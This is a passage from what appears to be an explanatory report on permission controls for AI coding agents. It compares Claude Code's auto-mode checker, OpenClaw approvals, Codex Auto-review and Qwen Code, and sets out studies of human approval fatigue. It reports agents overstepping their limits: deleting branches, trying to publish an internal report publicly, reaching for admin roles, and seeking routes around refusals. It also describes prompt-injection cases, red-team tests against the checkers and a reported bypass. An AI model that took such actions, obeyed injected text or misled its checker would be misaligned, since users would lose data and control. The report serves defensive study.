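Anthropic published these figures to support making a permission checker the default, so it had an interest in showing the weaknesses of user-written rules. In the checker's mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because commands matching them would skip the checker. These rules apply again when the user switches modes.

Developers also write security rules in ordinary language, and most of these rules have no matching control in the harness. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public files of standing instructions for Claude Code. A language model classified 870 passages from these files as security rules. About 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample and largely agreed on which rules had a match.

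In Yan's examples, a developer can use a deny-rule to enforce "never run npm publish", which refers to the command for releasing a JavaScript package. A deny-rule cannot enforce an instruction never to put customer secrets in logs, because it matches patterns in commands and cannot judge the meaning of the text being written.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain because Yan's method found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a set of files that a practitioner read in full. The sample also came from GitHub's ranked search results, so it may not represent all projects. Yan measured whether a suitable control existed, not whether developers had turned it on, so the share of written rules that the harness enforced may have been even lower.

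### OpenClaw's default and its reasons

As of late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed running commands without approval prompts as the default, both on the gateway's machine and on paired devices. When the user directs commands to a sandbox instead, the default is to deny them.

The default follows from OpenClaw's assumption that each gateway serves one trusted operator, who has chosen to give the agent this power. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says the no-prompt mode, which users call "YOLO" ("you only live once"), makes commands fast and suits trusted local automation or a machine already isolated by other means. But the post also calls the mode "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use".

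The post introduced an optional mode in which a second model reviews commands that the rules do not allow. OpenClaw kept the old default, saying it wanted to protect people without taking away the operator's choice. It said it would consider making the new mode the default for more users if the mode proved useful.

The no-prompt default is reasonable for someone running a fixed set of jobs on a spare computer. It is harder to justify for an assistant that reads email and web pages, because text from strangers can be unsafe even when the operator is trusted. The default also gives no protection against the agent's own mistakes.

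Turning approvals on would help with mistakes, but OpenClaw describes them as "guardrails for operator intent", not as protection against hostile users. If several people can message the same agent, each can direct its tools within the same permissions, whatever the approval settings. For people who do not trust one another, OpenClaw therefore recommends separate gateways, and preferably separate operating-system accounts or computers as well.

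When operators turn approvals on, OpenClaw now checks more than a command's wording. An allowlist entry can specify where a program is stored, so a program with the same name elsewhere does not match. If the user chooses "always allow", the saved permission covers only the same arguments in the same folder. OpenClaw also ties an approval to the program and, where it can identify one, the script that the user approved. If either changes before the command starts, OpenClaw refuses to run it. By default, it also refuses when it needs approval and cannot reach anyone to ask.

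These checks help ensure that OpenClaw runs what the user approved, but they do not predict what a script will do. OpenClaw describes its file check as "best-effort" because a script can load other files that the check does not cover. Another setting requires approval for code written directly in a command, even when the user has allowed the interpreter. This setting is off by default, but OpenClaw's security audit looks for setups that allow interpreters without it.

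### Where rules come from and what enforces them

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let users set an agent's permissions. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. For each system, they examined how users state their rules, how the software turns those rules into a policy, and what enforces the policy.

| How users state their rules | Proposals | Commercial agents |
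|---|---|---|
| They do not; a model predicts the rules or the product offers none | 5 | ChatGPT agent mode |
| In ordinary language | 6 | None |
| With security labels, such as public or private | 3 | None |
| By choosing from fixed options | 5 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT chat mode |
| As structured rules or program code | 3 | None |

One proposal appears twice in the table because it offers two methods. The review lists Codex only under fixed options, although OpenAI also documents rule files for it. This may be because Michael and Roesner explored the products through their menus, where a user might not find the files.

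Rules in ordinary language are easy for users to write, but they have to be translated into a policy, and a model may translate them incorrectly. Structured rules avoid the translation but take more effort to write. If a model instead predicts permissions from a request, the user has little to do but also little control.

Enforcement varies too. Twelve of the proposals use ordinary software to detect violations, and three of these also involve the user in the decision. Others use a model to judge compliance or to write code that judges it, and one relies on the agent to comply. Ordinary software gives consistent answers, but it can consistently misjudge what a command will do, as OpenClaw's command policy did.

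Michael and Roesner identify three aims in this research: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgment. None of the 21 proposals fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and none includes a proof that its enforcement software works correctly.

The commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions, but they usually either prompted the user often or let a model decide, with limited user control. Michael and Roesner found that the "Needs approval" setting in the Claude chatbot did not always produce a prompt. Claude created an email draft without asking, and they reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026. They could not inspect the products' internal code, and the products may have changed since.

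A rule is easier to enforce when it applies to a tool with one defined function. A harness can require approval for an MCP tool that deletes messages without working out what a shell will do with a line of text. The rule still may not specify which messages the agent should delete. In OpenClaw, for example, each saved permission for an MCP tool covers one tool on one server but allows any arguments.

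### What command rules do well

Command rules are most useful for exact, routine commands with predictable effects. Allowing an agent to view a list of proposed code changes saves the user from repeated prompts and gives the agent little power. Ask-rules and deny-rules can also catch ordinary mistakes. For example, an ask-rule for deleting shared branches could have made the agent in Anthropic's incident log wait for the user.

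If an allow-rule misses a harmless command, the user may have to answer an extra prompt, but if a deny-rule misses a dangerous one, the harness falls back on its other rules and settings, which may let the command run. A short list of allowed commands, with approval required for everything else, is therefore safer than a long list of forbidden ones. But it also produces more prompts, which gives users a reason to add the broad interpreter rules that undo the protection.

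Rules about a command's text do not control what a permitted program does once it is running, so a sandbox has to enforce firm limits on file and network access. A command's text also does not show whether the user wanted the action, since the same deletion command may be what one user asked for and a serious mistake for another.

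## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Unlike a command rule, a person asked to approve an action knows what they asked the agent to do. But the approval prompt protects them only if they read it, understand what the action will do, and refuse when they should.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in August 2026. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

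Careful reviewers would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were safe. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, someone who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who approved them all without reading would approve 100%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could reflect growing carelessness, better agents, or a different mix of users.

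Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they do say no when they have something they want to judge. But they reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, so there is no reason to expect them to refuse individual commands as often.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study that measured whether people approve dangerous commands. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its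 permission checker's decisions on the same commands.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the checker blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
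|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People would have added very little to the checker in this setting. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the checker alone.

The testers did worse on the commands that the checker missed, which is where a second safeguard is most useful. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Some commands may have had fewer obvious signs of danger, making them harder for both to catch. This evidence is weak because it rests on only 6 refusals in the first group.

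Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

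Fatigue also cannot be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it appeared early.

Anthropic, which sells the checker, has not listed the commands or said how many different ones it used. If there were only a few, the checker's 89% could depend heavily on how it handled one or two of them. The experiment also tested the checker only on dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Measuring its false-block rate, the share of legitimate actions it blocks, requires other tests.

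The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. They may also have assumed they couldn't do any damage in a paid study. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. People at their own computers could therefore do better or worse than 13.6%.

Each tester was given only one planted command, so the experiment also cannot show whether a small group of testers was consistently careful or most were attentive now and then. If some people reliably read what they approve, they could be valuable reviewers of an agent's work where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

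Willison agreed that the checker is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. This is consistent with the experiment, but the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

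### Earlier research on warnings

Security researchers found similar behaviour long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this work. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell reported that people tend to accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users looked at or understood the permissions an app requested during installation. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt's field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

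People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, an effect usually called habituation. An agent's approval prompts are especially likely to cause habituation because they can appear dozens of times in a session and nearly always concern harmless actions.

### Yan's simulated day

People did considerably better in Yan's experiment, which involved 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Yan preregistered the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions, covering morning email, a trip to the airport and evening tasks. The user's stated goals required 11 of these actions. The other 7 were out of scope, which Yan calls "overreach", such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount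 of money involved.

Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model let 8 actions run and asked the participant about the other 10, which included all 7 out-of-scope actions. The remaining 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

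The table shows how often people in each group approved the out-of-scope actions when prompted. The last column includes only people whose own rule was "ask".

| Out-of-scope action | Person reviewed every action | Model chose what to ask | Person wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
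| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who reviewed every action approved 96 of 238 out-of-scope actions, or about 40%. They let 94% of the required actions run, so they were distinguishing between the two kinds. Across all 18 actions, they approved about 73% of prompts, compared with 97% approved in Claude Code.

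The 40% figure probably overstates how often people made a mistake. Almost everyone allowed the call to the airport, which was harmless, and excluding it lowers the approval rate to 32%. Someone who sees an offer of travel insurance can also decide they want it and approve the purchase. Yan counted such approvals as overreach because the original task had not asked for insurance. A command that destroys a person's files is a clearer test of whether they are paying attention.

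After adjustment, the self-written rules gave about 20 percentage points less protection than reviewing every action, and the difference remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also blocked about 14 points less than the model's selection did, but that difference was no longer significant after the correction.

Participants deferred most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In this group, 148 out-of-scope actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

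An "ask" rule protects people only if they refuse harmful actions when prompted. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later prompted about that action because their rule was "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases.

People who had written rules may have approved more because they felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this explanation. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how well the system protected them. Writing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but it did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

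The simulation used no real money or accounts, and the average participant finished in about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited some people directly into the rule-writing group after the random assignment, but the result was similar among those originally assigned at random.

### Does the rarity of danger explain the difference?

People who reviewed every action in Yan's study refused about 60% of the out-of-scope ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. One possible reason is that 7 of Yan's 18 actions were out of scope, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session of prompts.

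Research on visual search gives some support to this explanation. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening experiment in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets that people missed. Experience does not remove the effect, which also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, much of the research on countermeasures has found the effect hard to reduce.

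No one has shown that the same effect explains the gap between the two studies, which differed in many other ways. Anthropic's testers judged commands while doing other work, and some had already answered more than 50 prompts. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, answered at most 18 prompts and had no other task.

Some of Yan's results also count against a simple version of the explanation. When the model chose what to ask about, 7 of the 10 prompts concerned out-of-scope actions, but people approved 46% of those actions, slightly more than when they reviewed everything. Making out-of-scope actions a larger share of the prompts did not help people catch them here. But these actions were common in every group, so this is weak evidence about what happens when they are very rare. A better test would show different groups the same prompts and vary only how often a dangerous one appears.

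### What developers say they do

Developers review some kinds of agent action less closely than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action. Of those surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Fewer said this about reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) than about using the internet or outside services (36%), which is one way those secrets could leak.

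Developers who reviewed code closely were not reliably more careful when approving actions. Among the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. A developer can return to a code change later and see exactly what is new, but when approving a command, they have to predict what it will do while they are busy with something else. The command's effects may also never appear in the code.

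Among surveyed developers, 70% of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey could not establish whether hearing about incidents makes people careless.

Some developers may rely on watching the agent and stopping it if necessary. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Anthropic's usage data is consistent with this. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often.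 Interrupting can correct an agent that is going off course, but it comes too late for a single command that does immediate damage.

Wu and colleagues accept that quick approval can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. They did not ask about allow-rules, which affect the number and kinds of prompts a developer sees.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

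Most respondents said they checked requests more carefully when they looked risky. About 77% did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and a request to run a Python script may look harmless.

Both surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on a related task, reviewing code written by an agent. In some tasks the code had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. This result is a reason to be cautious about the 48% who say they read requests carefully, although reviewing code is not the same as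 approving actions.

Participants in that study found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one with a visible failure. They found 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The extra alertness after a failure may not last long, though these numbers are small.

### What makes a prompt worth showing

A harness that shows fewer approval prompts can give each one a better chance of careful review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most of 15 production systems ask about individual commands or calls. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that such prompts use up attention that reviewers need for the dangerous ones. In Turan's example, one reviewer gets only five requests and reads each one, while another has reached the three-hundredth and approves it out of habit. Most people would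 consider the second reviewer's system safer because it asks about more actions. Turan doesn't test the argument with an experiment, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

Removing safe prompts also makes dangerous ones less rare among those that remain. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a filter removes 95% of the safe ones, the person sees about 51 prompts instead of 1,000, one of them dangerous. However, the filter has to be reliable, because if it mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one, the action runs without the person seeing it.

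Standing rules also reduce the number of prompts, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a considered preference. Yan suggests the software could instead detect a pattern and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one person. This adds another prompt that the user might accept without reading, but a narrow rule limits the damage if they do.

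When prompts become too frequent, some people turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports fell into both groups.

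Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information would help by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the full invoice data in a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

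Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
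| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence was associated with a further reduction, but only 20 people used each kind of prompt, so that difference could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as the prompts became more detailed, so part of the benefit may have come from people becoming more reluctant to approve anything.

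When shown the short description, the volunteers approved 55% of malicious requests, even though half of all requests were malicious. Seeing malicious requests often therefore does not make up for a prompt that omits what the person needs to know. Hossain and colleagues also warn that habituation could become the main problem in real use, where violations are much rarer than in their study.

Reading 50 detailed prompts at 33 seconds each would take nearly half an hour, and few people would keep that up for routine commands. The information in the prompts must also come from a source that a misled agent cannot influence. Hossain and colleagues' design uses a separate record of what the agent did, rather than the agent's account. It also lets the reviewer check the evidence, because a confident but wrong summary could persuade someone to approve a harmful action. They have not yet tested whether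 people would notice that a summary was wrong.

A refusal can be unclear too. Someone who denies an agent access to a password file may mean only that it should not open that file, or may mean that it should not do anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean, because agents commonly look for another way to complete a task after a refusal.

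Some actions may not need a prompt if the user can easily undo them. For these, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 34 of 175 answers about what would justify giving agents more autonomy mentioned limiting or reversing the damage from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

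Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the type of command. Deleting a file, for example, is much more serious without a recent backup. No harness can recall a sent email or make a published password secret again, so the user needs to see requests for such actions before the agent takes them.

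## Can a second model approve actions in a person's place?

A permission checker applies the same instructions to the fiftieth action in a session as to the first, and in Anthropic's experiment a checker caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers. But a checker has to infer from the conversation what the user meant. Published tests suggest that checkers are good at recognising obvious danger and much worse at telling whether the user authorised an action that looks ordinary.

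Anthropic calls its version auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. A project's settings file cannot put a session into the mode that skips all checks, so code from a stranger cannot turn off the checker that way.

### Which actions reach the checker

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that match the user's narrow allow-rules and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and edits outside the project.

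Anthropic lets project edits skip the checker because users can review them later with version control, which records changes to the code. This keeps routine programming fast. However, edits to protected files and folders normally go to the checker even when an allow-rule covers them. Anthropic's current documentation lists these files and folders, which include the agent's own settings and the scripts that run whenever a shell starts.

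An agent can also give part of its task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so whatever they ask for looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the delegated task before the subagent starts. It also checks the subagent's actions as they happen and reviews its work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a security warning attached.

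### How the checker decides

The checker works in two stages. In the first, a model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The checking model is instructed to judge what an action will do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checking model should evaluate the script's contents. This addresses a weakness of command rules, which check only that the command begins with "python".

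The instructions also tell the checker to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Neither a request to "clean up my branches" authorises deleting a batch of them, nor does the question "can we fix this?" authorise the agent to act. At launch, auto mode had more than twenty default block rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A few exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

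Users can describe which storage, code hosts and internal services belong to their organisation, because the checker otherwise treats nearly everything outside the project as external. They can also clear some blocks in conversation, but only with specific permission. For example, permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, has no effect unless the user names the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. Anthropic designed the checker never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

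### Why the checker sees so little

The checker is given the user's messages, the file of standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones such as file searches. It is not given the agent's explanations or tool outputs.

Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could use them to lead the checker to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removed the tool outputs because prompt injections arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside web address, the checker sees only the agent's attempt to send them, which the user did not request. Google shields its User Alignment Critic from web pages for the same reason.

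Anthropic also varied what the checker saw. When it saw the explanations and outputs, it did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript gave the agent's framing more influence. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

With this design, the checker often cannot determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job by a number that the user never mentioned, the checker may be unable to determine whether the agent found the number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Claude Code now supplies a few facts to make up for the missing outputs. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the harness looks up whether there are any and passes the answer to the checker.

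The agent still reads tool outputs, so a separate probe scans them first. If the probe finds what looks like an injection, it adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. An attack then has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and lead to an action that the checker accepts. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than defeating either layer alone, but acknowledges that such systems do not eliminate risk.

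### What happens after a block

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's use. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another was asked for read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions, and each agent then found a safer method or consulted the user.

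After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, which limits how long a misled agent can keep trying. If the checker fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

Often, nobody is available to approve actions during an unattended run. In Anthropic's original design, the run ended after repeated blocks. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues. This change can let more unattended jobs finish, but it also removes a point at which a misbehaving agent would have had to stop, although the checker still reviews its later actions.

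### How Codex and Qwen Code differ

OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a checker called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works freely within the sandbox's limits, and the checker reviews only requests to go beyond them. The checker therefore does not review harmful actions that stay within those limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI has a separate model approve or deny the agent's actions. The main agent's job is to finish the task, so it has an incentive to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The separate model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other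 three it stopped to ask the user.

Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba, has a checker much like Claude Code's, with a quick first stage and a reasoning second stage. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the quick stage takes about 0.3 seconds and the slower route 3 to 5 seconds. For most MCP tools, the checker sees the tool's name but not the details of the call. This keeps private data out of the checker, but it also causes the checker to block most such calls unless the user has written an allow-rule.

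| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox and other actions that need approval | Most actions other than reads and project edits |
| Sees tool outputs | No | Yes, in shortened form | No |
| Sees the agent's explanations | No | Its visible updates, but not its private reasoning | No |
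| Can look things up | No, but the harness supplies some facts | Yes, with read-only checks | No |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Interrupts the agent after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | Asks the user after 3 in a row |

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2% when other types of injection were included, such as those meant to delete or alter data. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review mostly allowed these other types because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

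Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks legitimate requests, but people approve nearly everything, so some of its denials may have been correct. OpenAI's own tests found cases where someone could mislead Auto-review, and the company does not present it as a security guarantee. OpenAI requires its own staff to use Codex in a sandbox and restricts which internet addresses Codex can contact.

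### Anthropic's first results

In its first published tests of auto mode, Anthropic measured false blocks by running the checker on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses using 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
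| Misses among 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most informative of these figures because it comes from actions that agents really tried to take. It is also the least precise, because it represents only about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

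The share of blocks that are justified depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, which is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published the real proportion. With a miss rate of 17%, the checker would block about 8.3 of the 10 and miss 1.7. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. Only about 8 of the roughly 48 blocks, or one in six, would be justified. If 100 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, about two-thirds of the same checker's blocks would be justified.

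Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for the reasoning stage because that stage removes most false alarms. With the same numbers, the quick stage alone would have blocked about 850 harmless actions and missed 0.7 dangerous ones. Adding the reasoning stage would have removed about 810 of those false alarms and let through one more dangerous action.

Most false blocks cause little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. But Claude Code lists recently blocked actions so that the user can approve them, and if five out of six are harmless, users may start approving these without reading them too.

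The number of blocks is also weak evidence of how many were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the checker "is doing real work". At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 calls, all harmless, would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one block.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the checker had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

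Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### The August 2026 evidence

When Anthropic announced in August that auto mode would become the default, it published more evidence, including a comparison of flagged sessions under auto mode and manual approval. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode did better than manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

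The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not show how often ordinary sessions go wrong. It could also mislead if Anthropic's safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

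The improvement on unseen attacks is more valuable than the overall fall to 7%, which includes attacks Anthropic had seen, because it suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. If the miss rate on unseen attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes would bring it down to about 8%. Neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects an agent to do unprompted.

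Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded.

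This result is limited evidence about auto mode because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own. With all permission checks turned off, the average attack success rate against them was only 0.09%, which left the checker almost nothing to stop. The test is better evidence for the value of a checker in Codex, where the success rate with full access and no Auto-review was 19.03%, more than three times the rate with Auto-review.

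Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test, and an attacker who adapted to the current models might do better. Ten repeats of 72 scenarios provide less information than 720 different attacks would. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test did not cover the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which might get a different result now.

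Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a prompt injection that succeeded against auto mode in most of a small number of trials, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that a misled agent could use to do harm.

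### What happens when the request is vague

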